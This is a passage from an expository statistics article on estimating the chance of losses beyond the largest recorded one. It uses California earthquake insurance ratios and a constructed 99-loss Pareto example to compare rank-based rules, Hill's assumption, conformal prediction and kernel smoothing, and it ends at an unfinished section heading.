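# Estimating the Probability of Losses Larger Than Any Yet Observed

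## Loss records and the range they leave unobserved

Setting a price or a reserve sometimes requires estimating the probability of losses larger than any in a list of past losses, such as those from earthquakes or bank fraud. The list is the loss record, its largest entry is the sample maximum, and all sizes above that entry make up the unobserved range. Statistical models routinely assign probabilities to the unobserved range, but the record contains no losses that large to check them against.

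*Extreme Value Theory as a Risk Management Tool* (Embrechts, Resnick and Samorodnitsky, 1999) opens with the yearly loss ratios of California earthquake insurance from 1971 to 1993, taken from Jaffee and Russell's *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks* (1996). A loss ratio is a year's claims as a percentage of its premiums. The ratio was zero in four of the 23 years, and the median was 3.2. Claims exceeded premiums only in 1989, the year of the Loma Prieta earthquake near San Francisco, when the ratio was 129.8. On 17 January 1994 an earthquake struck Northridge, in Los Angeles, and the ratio for that year was 2272.7, more than 17 times the previous maximum and more than seven times the sum of all 23 earlier ratios. According to the R Street Institute's *The California Earthquake Authority*, Northridge cost insurers over four times the earthquake premiums they had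 collected in the state from 1969 through 1994.

The 2272.7% loss ratio for 1994 probably mixes lines of insurance. It equals $12.5 billion of losses divided by $550 million, roughly the earthquake premium of 1993, but Roth (1998), in *Earthquake Insurance Protection in California*, gives $12.5 billion as the insured losses across every kind of policy, including car and ordinary homeowners' cover. The California Department of Insurance's *1991-2025 California P&C Historical Premium and Loss* gives 1192% for the earthquake line alone, from $7.4 billion of losses on $623 million of earned premium. Even this official ratio is about nine times the 1989 peak. An entry in a loss record can also be an estimate, and a poor one at first. Roth's table of industry estimates for the 1994 loss starts at $2.5 billion in February 1994 and reaches $12.5 billion only in July 1995, and a later report by the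 California Department of Insurance gives $15.3 billion.

Whether a loss is a record can also depend on the unit. In the department's table for homeowners' insurance, the highest yearly loss up to 2016 was $4.7 billion, and losses then reached $15.4 billion in 2017 and $26.3 billion in 2025. Relative to premiums, however, losses were higher in 2017 (201%) than in 2025 (170%), so 2025 was not a record by that measure. Many methods for the unobserved range assume that losses are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and any of them was equally likely to be the largest. Dividing by premiums makes old years only roughly comparable with new ones, because the share of properties insured can also change. Roth reports that fewer than 10% of Californian homes and commercial buildings had earthquake cover in 1971, while about 40% of homes around Northridge had it in 1994.

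### Sizes, probabilities and tails

An exceedance probability is the chance that a new loss is larger than a stated size. Catastrophe modellers often quote it for a whole year's losses. Churney and Gambrill (2014), writing for the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, put the chance of more than $9 billion in insured residential earthquake losses in California at about 1% a year. The 99% quantile, the size that a year's losses stay below with probability 99%, is therefore about $9 billion. Banks call their loss quantiles value at risk, which *Value at Risk and Extreme Returns* (2000) defines as the amount a portfolio loses with a given small probability over a fixed number of days.

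A return level is a quantile expressed in years. An event with a 1% yearly chance happens once a century on average, so $9 billion is also the hundred-year return level. The term can mislead, because a hundred-year loss has about a 26% chance of occurring at least once in any given thirty years if the years are independent. Insurers use return levels when they buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Under an excess-of-loss treaty, the reinsurer pays the part of a loss above an agreed size, and Embrechts and colleagues note that the parties typically set that size as a return level.

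Kinds of risk differ in how fast the exceedance probability falls as the size of the loss grows. Embrechts and colleagues set an exercise in which claims follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $10,000. About one such claim in 150 exceeds $50,000, and about one in 22,000 exceeds $100,000. Doubling the threshold from $50,000 to $100,000 therefore divides the probability by nearly 150, and doubling it again to $200,000 divides it by a further 22,000.

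A heavy tail falls more slowly than an exponential one. In a power-law, or Pareto, tail, the exceedance probability is proportional to loss size raised to the power minus alpha, where alpha is the tail index. If alpha is 1.5, doubling the loss size divides the probability by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, whether the starting size is a million dollars or a billion. A smaller alpha means a heavier tail. Many formulas instead use the shape parameter xi, which equals 1/alpha, or about 0.67 in this example.

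Embrechts and colleagues say that alpha is often between 1 and 2 in insurance, and between 2 and 5 for daily returns on shares. Their own estimate for 8,043 industrial fire claims is between 1.1 and 1.4. When alpha is below 2, the variance is infinite, so the average of a record stabilizes slowly and a single new loss can change it a lot. When alpha is below 1, the expected loss is also infinite, and no finite premium would cover it.

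### A record whose true tail is known

It is hard to tell how wrong a method is on real losses, because nobody knows their true tail. A made-up record with a known tail avoids this problem. The one used here has 99 losses, in millions, and the *j*-th largest is (100/*j*)^(2/3). The largest is about 21.5, the next two are about 13.6 and 10.4, and the smallest is just over 1. The true probability that a loss exceeds *x* is *x*^(−1.5) for any *x* of at least 1, so alpha is 1.5, in the middle of the insurance range. The power-law form is conventional. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) describes Pareto-type models as a frequent starting point in reinsurance.

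The 99 losses are the values whose true exceedance probabilities are 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 99%, so the true probability of a loss above the sample maximum is 1%. A real sample of 99 from this distribution would scatter around those values, widely at the top. Because this record has no sampling error, any error a method makes on it comes from the method itself.

### The zero above the maximum

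The most direct way to estimate the probability that a loss exceeds a given size is to divide the number of recorded losses above that size by the total number recorded. This estimate, called the empirical distribution, requires no assumption about the shape of the tail and works well within the range of recorded losses.

| Size (millions) | Losses above it, out of 99 | Empirical exceedance probability | True exceedance probability |
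|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| 5 | 8 | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 3 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 1 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

Past 21.5 million the count is zero and stays there. Embrechts and colleagues accordingly use counting only at levels well within the data.

Nobody who works with such records takes the zero probability they give to larger losses as an estimate of the danger. At the end of 1986, the empirical distribution for the California series gave no probability to any ratio above 17.4. The 1987 ratio was 22.8, which remained the maximum until the 1989 ratio reached 129.8. The Northridge earthquake followed five years later. In the department's official series, no earthquake loss ratio from 2006 to 2025 is above 0.71%, so an empirical distribution based on those twenty years alone would give no probability to a ratio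 of 1%.

The point at which the estimated probability drops to zero also depends partly on chance. In the exponential exercise, the largest of 100 claims has a 49% chance of reaching $50,000. Two insurers with identical risks could easily finish the year with largest claims of $45,000 and $60,000. The first would then estimate a zero probability of a $50,000 claim from its own record, and the second a positive one, only because different claims happened to occur.

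Losses above a certain size sometimes do have zero probability, but the evidence for this comes from outside the loss record. In an example of Roth's, an insurer covers 100,000 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area with an average replacement cost of $200,000. Its loss on the buildings cannot exceed $20 billion, the cost of replacing them all. The regulator's estimate of the loss from a major earthquake, after deductibles, is $340 million. The ceiling is nearly 60 times that estimate, and someone has to decide how much probability to assign to losses between the two.

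Insurers sometimes act as if the probability of the largest losses were zero. Roth writes that actuaries setting earthquake rates normally left out the largest earthquakes, and that insuring the risk responsibly meant assuming that none of magnitude 7.8 or more would occur while the policies ran. Yet the seismologists he cites estimated a 6% to 9% chance of an earthquake that size in southern California within thirty years. Leaving it out of the rate was a choice about what premiums should pay for and did not make the earthquake less likely.

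### How much, how far and at what cost

If the zero is wrong, another estimate has to replace it, and people often confuse three questions at this point. The first is how much probability lies above the sample maximum, which is called the tail mass. The second is how that probability is spread over sizes, such as whether a loss that breaks the record will probably exceed it by a tenth or by a factor of ten. The third is how much of the expected loss comes from losses above the maximum. This part is called the hidden mean because the record contains no losses of that size.

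All three can be calculated exactly in the 99-loss example. The tail mass is 1%. Of the losses that exceed the recorded maximum, about 35% are more than twice as large as it and about 3% are more than ten times as large. Their average size is about 64.6 million, so the hidden mean is 1% of that, or about 0.65 million. This is more than a fifth of the total expected loss of 3 million.

A model can answer one of these questions correctly and still get the others wrong. Suppose a model has the 1% exactly right but assumes that the probability falls exponentially above the maximum, and that losses above the maximum exceed it by 5 million on average. Its hidden mean is then about 0.27 million, well under half the true figure. If the same 1% instead has a power-law tail with an alpha of 1, the hidden mean is infinite. Errors can also cancel. A model with half the true tail mass and twice the true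 average size of losses above the maximum has the right hidden mean, but it underestimates how often the record will be broken.

The relevant quantity depends on the decision. An insurer deciding whether to buy cover above its worst past loss may care mostly about the tail mass, which is the probability of a loss above that level. Its solvency depends on the spread, and a fair premium for unlimited cover depends on the expected loss.

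Investors in catastrophe bonds receive separate figures for these things. They lose some or all of their principal if a disaster passes a set trigger. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies financial risk, lists the figures as the probability of any loss, the probability that the loss exceeds the bond's upper limit, and the expected share of principal lost. For a bond covering the layer from 21.5 to 43.1 million in the 99-loss example, the true figures for the next loss are 1%, 0.35% and 0.59%. The price depends most on the expected share lost, which can't be calculated without an assumption about how loss sizes are distributed.

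The ranking of the losses is evidence about the tail mass, the probability that a new loss exceeds all past ones, since a new loss that is exchangeable with *n* old ones has one chance in *n* + 1 of being the largest. Ranks contain no information about distance, so the spread of that probability over larger losses must be estimated another way. Kernel smoothing replaces each past loss with a small bump of probability, and the shape and width of the bumps determine the spread. Using the generalised Pareto distribution instead relies on a theorem about losses above high thresholds. These estimates can be tested where larger losses are available: in simulations with a known tail, in big samples from which the tester holds back the largest losses, and in events like Northridge that exceeded every loss in a record somebody had already modelled.

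The hidden mean is sensitive to the most extreme loss sizes, where even those tests have too few cases. Estimates of it therefore depend more on evidence from outside the loss record, such as the length of a fault or the strength of a building. Roth argues that past earthquake losses are no use for predicting future ones at a particular place, and that insurers must rely on engineering and geology. The industry had largely adopted this approach by 2001, when the American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance Industry Catastrophe Management Practices* called the shortcomings of historical loss experience clear and reported that catastrophe models were widely used to set hurricane and earthquake rates.

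## What follows from rank alone, with no assumption about the tail

If a new loss is exchangeable with the *n* recorded losses and no two losses can be equal, each of the *n* + 1 losses is equally likely to be the largest, so the new loss exceeds the recorded maximum with probability 1/(*n* + 1). Similarly, if the recorded losses and the next *m* losses are all exchangeable, at least one of the next *m* exceeds the recorded maximum with probability *m*/(*n* + *m*). After the 99 losses in the made-up example, this probability is 1% for the next loss, about 9% for the next ten and 50% for the next 99.

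The argument uses only the order of the losses, so it holds for both heavy and light tails. It also assumes that no two losses can be equal. If rounding or policy limits produce ties, 1/(*n* + 1) is an upper limit on the probability that the next loss exceeds all *n* observed losses.

Insurers can apply the rule to the probable maximum loss, roughly the worst loss likely to happen. Wilkinson, in *Estimating Probable Maximum Loss with Order Statistics*, derives six estimates from a list of 100 claims. The simplest is the largest claim, $576,525. The next 100 claims have an even chance of including a larger one, by the rank rule. Wilkinson's highest estimate, $988,044, comes from an upper bound on the expected largest claim that holds for every distribution with a given mean and variance. Wilkinson estimates the variance from the same 100 claims, but if alpha is below 2, the true variance is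 infinite and there is no such bound.

### How much one record can differ from the average

The figure 1/(*n* + 1) is an average over all the records that might have occurred. The probability of exceeding the largest recorded loss is low if the record happens to contain a huge loss, and higher if it doesn't. If the losses are independent draws from one continuous distribution, this variation can be calculated exactly.

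Each loss has an exceedance probability, and across losses this probability is uniform between 0 and 1. For example, 1% of losses have an exceedance probability below 1%. The tail mass above the sample maximum, *W*, is the smallest of *n* of these probabilities. It is greater than *w* only if all *n* of them are, so the probability that *W* exceeds *w* is (1 − *w*)^*n*. This is the Beta(1, *n*) distribution, and its mean is 1/(*n* + 1). *What You See and What You Don't See* (Taleb, 2020) points out that this result doesn't depend on the thickness of the tail.

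Setting (1 − *w*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the tail mass. The solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 99 losses the bound is 2.98%, about three times the mean. The median is 0.70%, and in one record in twenty the tail mass is less than 0.05%. Across the middle 90% of records, the tail mass therefore varies by a factor of almost 60. A longer record makes the tail mass smaller but doesn't narrow that factor.

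At the end of 1993, the California earthquake series had 23 yearly loss ratios. Based on rank alone, 1994 had a 1 in 24 chance of setting a record, or about 4%, and the upper bound on the tail mass was 12%. Both figures assume that the years are exchangeable, which is doubtful for this series. Neither figure measures how far a new record would exceed the old one, and the next record was 17 times the old one.

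The variation between records also explains why the rank rule gives a 50% chance that the next 99 losses will include a new maximum, while a tail mass fixed at 1% would give 63%. The rule averages over records with different tail masses, and a tail mass of 2% raises the chance less than a tail mass near zero lowers it.

The two insurers with identical exponential claims had largest claims, out of 100, of $45,000 and $60,000. The true chance that the next claim exceeds the maximum is therefore 1.1% for the first insurer and 0.25% for the second. The rank rule does not use the amounts, so it gives both insurers the average over possible samples, 0.99%.

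For the same reason, ranks can't show how far above the maximum the next record will fall. Taking the logarithm of every loss in the 99-loss example, past and future, changes neither their order nor the 1% chance that the next loss sets a record, so any method based only on ranks treats the two scales identically. But losses that break the record are on average three times the old maximum on the original scale, and only 22% above it on the logarithmic scale.

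### Hill's assumption

The probability 1/(*n* + 1) is a theorem only before anyone looks at the losses. An insurer that knows its largest loss was 21.5 million wants the probability that the next loss will exceed that amount, which the theorem doesn't give. In 1968 the statistician Bruce Hill proposed assuming that 1/(*n* + 1) still applies. Under his assumption, A(*n*), the next observation is equally likely to fall into any of the *n* + 1 gaps created by the *observed* values, including the open-ended gap above the maximum. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) describes A(*n*) as a post-data assumption for cases without strong prior knowledge about the form of the distribution. Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, offered it as a solution to the problem of Bayesian prediction without a parametric model.

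*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back before Hill to Harold Jeffreys, who in 1939 treated a third observation as equally likely to fall below, between or above the first two. Jeffreys saw this as a natural way to express ignorance. Ronald Fisher objected that such a probability has meaning only as a frequency over hypothetical repetitions, and is not a coherent degree of belief about a particular case.

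Hill himself found that no ordinary probability distribution satisfies A(*n*), as Lane and Sudderth (1978) recount in *Diffuse Models for Sampling and Predictive Inference*. To see why for a record of one loss, let *c* be any size that the first loss might exceed. Under the assumption, whenever the first loss is above *c*, the second is larger still with probability one half. By exchangeability, it is just as likely that both are above *c* and the first is the larger. The probabilities of these two cases add up to the whole probability that the first loss is above *c*, so whenever one loss is above *c*, the other must be too. Since *c* was arbitrary, the two losses would have to be equal, but the assumption excludes ties.

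The last step combines infinitely many values of *c*, so it relies on countable additivity, the standard rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up. Lane and Sudderth note that distributions satisfying A(*n*) for every *n* exist if additivity holds only for finite collections of events. Datta and colleagues explain that such distributions have a kind of inconsistency, in which an event can have a lower probability overall than under every one of a set of exhaustive conditions. Someone who bet according to all these probabilities would accept a collection of bets that is certain to lose money.

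An insurer who needs one probability for one renewal may not worry much about infinite collections of bets. A more practical objection is that insurers nearly always know something that connects the size of a loss with its rarity. If the largest past loss was close to the cost of replacing every insured building, 1/(*n* + 1) is too high. If claims are known to be roughly exponential, the insurer with the $60,000 maximum should get a lower probability than the other insurer. The assumption is reasonable only for someone who would learn nothing about the tail mass from the amounts of past losses.

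Users of A(*n*) mostly avoid adding further assumptions. Nonparametric predictive inference, the family of methods built on it, gives an event a lower and an upper probability. The lower one is the total probability of the gaps that lie entirely inside the event, and the upper one is the total for all gaps that overlap it. In the 99-loss example, the lower and upper probabilities that the next loss exceeds 10 million are 3% and 4%, and the true probability is 3.2%. For both 50 million and 50 billion they are 0 and 1%, because the gap above the maximum has no upper end. *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026) extends the approach to observations known only to lie within a range, but requires a further assumption about how those observations share their probability.

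To get a single distribution, we need a rule for spreading probability inside each gap. *Posterior inference via Hill's prediction model* (2026) spreads it evenly, for quantities between 0 and 1. That can't work above the largest observed loss if losses are unbounded, because 1% spread evenly over an infinite range has zero density everywhere. A ceiling on losses makes the calculation possible but determines the result. With a maximum possible loss of 1 billion, the 99-loss example would get a hidden mean of 5.1 million, nearly eight times the true 0.65 million. Doubling the ceiling would roughly double the hidden mean.

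### Where conformal prediction becomes infinite

Conformal prediction, a popular way of putting error margins on the output of machine-learning models, uses the same ranks. If the data are exchangeable, it produces a range that contains the next observation with at least a chosen probability, whatever the distribution. Its simplest form is much older than the name. *Validity, consonant plausibility measures, and conformal prediction* (2020) credits Samuel Wilks (1941) with prediction intervals between two ranked observations. The coverage of such an interval is the number of gaps it spans divided by *n* + 1.

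The method's upper limit for the next loss is the *k*th smallest observed loss, where *k* is (*n* + 1) times the desired coverage, rounded up. With 99 losses and 95% coverage, *k* is 95 and the limit is 7.4 million. With 99% coverage, *k* is 99 and the limit is the sample maximum, 21.5 million. With 99.5% coverage, *k* is 100, which exceeds the number of losses, so the limit is infinity by convention.

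*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) describes this limitation for floods and financial crises, where regulators can require very high coverage. The infinite range satisfies the guarantee, since the next loss is certain to be finite, but it gives no usable height for a flood wall. A finite limit with 99.9% coverage requires at least 999 observations, which for yearly maximum floods means at least 999 years of comparable measurements.

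Even the finite limits guarantee their coverage only on average. Pasche and colleagues note that the coverage for any particular data set follows a Beta distribution. When the limit is the sample maximum, the chance of exceeding it is Beta(1, *n*) again, so if an insurer uses the 21.5 million limit for 99% coverage, the true coverage could easily be 97% or 99.9%. To avoid the infinite range, they fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest values, which gives a finite limit but adds an assumption about the tail.

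### The part of the mean above the maximum

The hidden mean depends on the sizes of losses as well as their ranks, so it too needs a tail assumption. Taleb shows that its average over all possible records is the expected maximum of *n* + 1 losses divided by *n* + 1, because a new loss has one chance in *n* + 1 of exceeding the record, and when it does, it is the maximum of all *n* + 1. This holds for any continuous distribution, but ranks alone don't determine the expected maximum.

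The calculation can be finished if losses follow a power law. The exceedance probability is then (*L*/*x*)^alpha for all *x* above a minimum loss *L*, with alpha above 1 so that the mean is finite. The true mean is *L* × alpha/(alpha − 1). The hidden mean, the part that comes from losses above the sample maximum *K*, is the true mean multiplied by (*L*/*K*)^(alpha − 1). Since the tail mass *W* is (*L*/*K*)^alpha, the hidden share of the true mean is *W*^(1 − 1/alpha). In the 99-loss example, where *W* is exactly 1% and alpha is 1.5, this share is the cube root of 0.01, or 21.5%.

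For the average over records, *W* has to follow its Beta(1, *n*) distribution. The average of *W*^(1 − 1/alpha) is then very nearly

Gamma(2 − 1/alpha) × *n*^(1/alpha − 1),

where Gamma is the function that extends factorials to fractions. For any alpha above 1 it lies between 0.88 and 1 here, so the power of *n* matters far more. With an alpha of 1.5 and 99 losses, the formula gives 0.893 × 0.216, or about 19%. This is a little lower than the 21.5% of the example because the example holds *W* at its mean, while real records vary. With an alpha of 1.1 and 1,000 losses it gives 0.955 × 0.534, or about 51%. More than half of the expected loss then comes from sizes that the record doesn't contain.

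| Alpha | Hidden share, 99 losses | 1,000 losses | 10,000 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 63% | 51% | 41% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 8.9% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

More data reduces the hidden share very slowly when alpha is near 1. Halving it takes eight times as many losses if alpha is 1.5, and 2,048 times as many if alpha is 1.1. The hidden share is also very sensitive to alpha. If the 8,043 industrial fire claims that Embrechts and colleagues studied followed a power law throughout, the hidden share would be anywhere from 7% to 42% across their range for alpha, even though most insurers would consider that a large record.

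For a normal distribution, by contrast, Taleb calculates that the hidden mean is about 0.025 standard deviations with 100 observations and a true mean of zero. The ordinary sampling error of the average is 0.1 standard deviations, four times as much. With 1,000 observations the figures are 0.0032 and 0.032, so the hidden mean shrinks faster than the sampling error, which statisticians already allow for.

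The sample mean is still unbiased. Averaged over all possible records, it equals the true mean whenever that is finite. But a few records contain an enormous loss and have sample means that are far too high, so the sample means of the other records must be too low on average. The 99 losses of the example have a mean of 2.49 million, against a true mean of 3 million. With the other 98 losses unchanged, the largest would have had to be about 72 million to bring the sample mean up to 3 million. Only about 15% of such records contain a loss that big. In Taleb's simulation with an alpha of 1.25 and 1,000 observations, the sample mean was below the true mean about 80% of the time. An insurer that sets premiums at its average past loss will therefore probably undercharge.

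### What no method can learn without assumptions

There is a proof that no better estimator of the mean exists. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, considered confidence intervals that must work for every distribution in a very broad class. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, state the result for the class of distributions with all moments finite, which already excludes power laws. Any interval that is certain to be finite under even one of these distributions has a guaranteed coverage of zero over the class.

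The proof supposes a large loss so rare that the sample is unlikely to include it. Suppose that one loss in 10,000 in the 99-loss example is really 100 billion. About 99% of records with 99 losses would not include such a loss, yet the true mean would be 13 million instead of 3 million. Making the rare loss larger raises the mean without limit but does not change the records that lack it. An interval that covered every such possibility would have to be infinite.

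Standard methods have the same limitation. Romano and Wolf consider a quantity that is nearly always 0 and very occasionally 1. If the chance of a 1 is 0.05%, then 95% of records with 99 entries contain only zeros. The bootstrap measures uncertainty by resampling the record, so for these records it produces only zeros and its estimate of the uncertainty is zero. Such methods become accurate for any fixed distribution as the record grows, but how long the record must be depends on the distribution, which is unknown.

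If the maximum possible loss is known, valid intervals for the mean are possible again, though they may be too wide to be useful. One early method that Romano and Wolf discuss allows for an error of about 1.36/√*n* at every point of the empirical distribution. With 99 losses, the upper limit for the mean is found by moving nearly 14% of the probability to the maximum. If that maximum is the $20 billion replacement cost in Roth's example, the upper limit is about $2.7 billion above the average of the record. Romano and Wolf construct an interval that is as short as the usual approximate one in large samples, but for losses this skewed, the record has to be long before that matters.

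Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, observe that valid lower bounds on the mean are possible for quantities that can't be negative, because the undetected probability can lie in only one direction. They prove that a test statistic proposed in 2003 gives exactly valid lower bounds at every sample size. This asymmetry works against the insurer, which can show from its record alone that its expected loss is at least some amount, but not that it is at most any amount.

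These results concern the mean, which one remote possibility can change without limit. For the tail mass, rank already gives the average and an upper bound. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method, even one that uses the loss sizes, can estimate the tail mass to within a small percentage error for every continuous distribution, however long the record becomes. For any method, there is a distribution on which its relative error exceeds some fixed amount, with at least some fixed probability, at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

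Mossel and Ohannessian's main proof is for discrete outcomes. It starts from a distribution in which each outcome is half as likely as the one before, and groups the outcomes into adjacent pairs that split their probability either 1:3 or 3:1. Sometimes a sample includes the first member of a pair and nothing beyond it. Two distributions that split that pair differently can produce this same sample, even though their probabilities beyond it are in the ratio 7 to 5. Any estimator gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one. For continuous losses, they shift probability between neighbouring intervals of an exponential distribution in the same way. The guaranteed error in the discrete proof is tiny, about one part in 10,000, and they did not try to improve it. The theorem therefore rules out convergence to the right answer, but rough estimates may still be good enough in practice.

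The discrete version applies to risks that come in types instead of sizes. For example, a bank may want the probability that its next fraud case is of a type it has never seen. The usual estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited partly to Alan Turing, is the share of past cases whose type occurred exactly once. If 12 of 100 cases were the only ones of their type, the estimate is 12%. This is the share of cases that would have been new if the other 99 had been seen first. Applying the same procedure to *n* loss sizes gives an estimate of 1/*n* for a new maximum, because only the largest loss exceeds all the others.

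The Good-Turing estimate is reliable in absolute terms for any distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/*n*, so with 10,000 cases the typical error is at most about 0.8 percentage points. An error of that size is acceptable if the probability of an unseen type is 12%, but it makes the estimate useless if the probability is 0.01%. Relative accuracy depends on the tail. Following *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), Mossel and Ohannessian explain that the estimate converges in relative terms when the expected number of types seen once keeps growing with the sample size. This holds for power laws but not for the halving distribution. Heavy tails therefore make the probability of something new easier to estimate, because rare types keep appearing in the sample, but they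 make the expected loss harder to estimate.

Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) conclude in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that regions without data contain no information, so any guarantee there requires additional assumptions. Sometimes a single assumption is enough. Mossel and Ohannessian show that if the distribution is known to be geometric, meaning that each outcome is less likely than the previous one by a constant factor, a simple estimator converges in relative terms. This works because every observation helps to estimate that factor, which determines the whole tail.

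## What kernel smoothing puts above the largest loss

A kernel density estimate spreads each recorded loss over nearby sizes, so it assigns some probability to losses above the largest one recorded. Statisticians have fitted these estimates to insurance claims and banks' operational losses, and one computer security model applies the same smoothing to expert ratings.

Building the estimate starts with a bump shape, or kernel, that is symmetric about zero and encloses an area of one. The usual choice is the standard normal density, phi, which gives a Gaussian kernel. Then choose a bandwidth *h*, centre a copy of the bump on each loss *x_k* with standard deviation *h* and area 1/*n*, and add up the copies. The height of the resulting curve at size *x* is

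(1/*n*) × the sum over all *k* of (1/*h*) × phi((*x* − *x_k*)/*h*).

To get a probability from this curve, work out how much of each bump lies above *x*. For the bump centred on *x_k* the share is Phi((*x_k* − *x*)/*h*), where Phi is the standard normal distribution function. Rached and Larsson (2019), in *Tail Distribution and Extreme Quantile Estimation Using Non-parametric Approaches*, give the matching formula for the probability below *x*. Setting *x* equal to the sample maximum gives the estimated tail mass:

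(1/*n*) × the sum over all *k* of Phi((*x_k* − *x_max*)/*h*).

The largest loss contributes exactly 1/2 to this sum, because half of its bump lies above it. Every other loss contributes between 0 and 1/2. The tail mass therefore lies between 1/(2*n*) and 1/2 for any record and any bandwidth. It falls towards 1/(2*n*) as the bumps narrow and rises towards 1/2 as they widen without limit.

Ties at the maximum raise the lower bound on the estimated probability of a larger loss, because each tied loss puts half its weight above the maximum. If ten of 99 recorded claims equal a policy limit of 21.5 million, the estimate puts at least 5% of the probability above that limit, although no payment can exceed it.

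Based on rank alone, the probability of a loss above the largest of *n* observed losses is 1/(*n* + 1) on average. A kernel estimate gives about half of that when the gap between the two largest losses is many bandwidths wide. For power-law losses, this gap grows with the length of the record while the usual bandwidths shrink, so the estimate approaches 1/(2*n*). The factor of one half arises because the kernel centered on the largest loss is symmetric, so it doesn't depend on how the losses are distributed.

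### Bandwidths chosen for the body of the distribution

Most bandwidth rules try to minimize the total squared error of the estimated density across all loss sizes. *Lecture Notes on Nonparametrics* (Hansen, 2009) derives the trade-off. Wide bumps blur the curve, which adds a squared bias proportional to *h*^4, while narrow bumps leave it ragged, with a variance proportional to 1/(*nh*). The best *h* is *n*^(−1/5) times a constant that depends on the curvature of the unknown true density. Bernard Silverman proposed computing that constant as if the data were normal, which makes *h* equal to 1.06 standard deviations times *n*^(−1/5).

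The most commonly used version, according to Charpentier and Flachaire (2015) in *Log-Transform Kernel Density Estimation of Income Distribution*, replaces 1.06 with 0.9. It also replaces the standard deviation with the interquartile range divided by 1.349 if that is smaller, because a few extreme values can inflate the standard deviation. In the 99-loss example, the standard deviation is 2.78 million and the adjusted interquartile range is 0.97 million, so *h* is 0.9 × 0.97 × 99^(−1/5), or about 0.35 million.

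The second-largest loss in the example is 8 million, or 23 bandwidths, below the maximum, so its kernel adds almost nothing above the maximum. The estimated probability of a larger loss is therefore half of 1/99, about 0.5%, compared with a true 1%. An error of a factor of two would be acceptable if the estimate put the probability in the right place, but it does not.

With a Gaussian kernel, at least 99% of the estimated probability above the maximum lies within 2.6 bandwidths of it, which here means below 22.4 million. Only about 6% of losses above the maximum are actually that small. A loss of 25 million is ten bandwidths above the maximum, and the estimated probability of exceeding it is of order 10^−25, compared with a true probability of 0.8%.

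Silverman's normal rule, which uses the factor 1.06 and the plain standard deviation, gives a bandwidth of 1.17 million on the same record. The estimated probability of a loss above the observed maximum stays at 0.5%, but that of a loss above 25 million becomes about one in 60,000. The two standard rules give estimates that differ by a factor of 10^20 at a size only 16% above the largest loss, and the larger estimate is still about 500 times too small.

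A wider bandwidth would not repair this. Raising the tail mass to 1% would require an *h* of about 6.9 million, 20 times the usual value. The estimate would then put more than a third of its probability on losses below zero, and it would still give losses above 100 million a probability of less than 10^−30, when the true probability is 0.1%.

The rules go wrong because the tail contributes almost nothing to squared error. In the 99-loss example, sizes above the maximum account for less than five millionths of the integrated square of the true density, so an estimate of zero there would lose almost no accuracy by this measure. Markovich, in *Nonparametric estimation of a heavy-tailed density*, makes the same point about the usual error measures. According to Bolancé (2010), in *Optimal inverse Beta(3,3) transformation in kernel density estimation*, the tail needs much more smoothing than the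 area around the peak, so a single bandwidth can't suit both.

The kernel estimate is also unreliable below the largest loss. Béranger, Duong and colleagues (2017), in *Exploratory data analysis for moderate extreme values using non-parametric kernel methods*, warn that a fixed bandwidth produces spurious bumps in a heavy tail. In the example, these bumps appear around 10.4, 13.6 and 21.5 million, with almost no probability between them. The true chance of a loss between 15 and 20 million is 0.6%, but the estimate gives about one in four million.

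Real records have the same problem. One operational-risk data set in Bolancé and Guillén's *Kernel density estimation in R* has 1,000 losses, with a mean of 42, a standard deviation of 292 and a maximum of 5,122. Silverman's 0.9 rule gives a bandwidth of at most 66, whatever the quartiles are, so at least 99% of the estimated probability above the maximum lies within about 3% of that maximum.

Another symmetric kernel, the Epanechnikov, is an upside-down parabola that minimizes the squared error and is exactly zero beyond one bandwidth. With Hansen's constant for this kernel, the estimate for the 99 losses gives no probability to losses above 24.1 million. The empirical distribution gives none above the largest observed loss, which is 2.6 million lower.

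### Smoothing does not add a hidden mean

A symmetric bump centred on a loss has its mean at that loss, provided it has a mean. The mean of the whole estimate is the average of the bump means, so it equals the sample mean. Hansen proves this for every bandwidth in a few lines of integration. In the 99-loss example, the smoothed distribution has a mean of 2.49 million, the same as the sample mean, although the true mean is 3 million. The upper half of the bump centred on the largest loss, 21.5 million, raises the mean by the same amount that the lower half reduces it.

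Smoothing raises the variance, by *h*² for a Gaussian kernel. Here it rises from 7.63 to 7.76, but the true variance is infinite.

A reinsurer could still use such an estimate to set a price. Under the smoothed distribution, unlimited cover for the part of a loss above 21.5 million has an expected cost of *h* × phi(0)/99, or about 1,400 per new loss. The true expected cost is about 431,000, so the reinsurer would charge roughly a three-hundredth of the fair premium. The price is also proportional to the bandwidth *h*, so doubling *h* would double the price without any new evidence about large losses.

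Bumps near zero can also put probability on negative losses. Cutting off the negative part and rescaling the rest raises the mean, and Charpentier and Flachaire note that this also makes large values more probable. But the size of that increase depends on how many small losses lie near zero, which has nothing to do with the tail.

### When the kernel's tail is lighter than the data's

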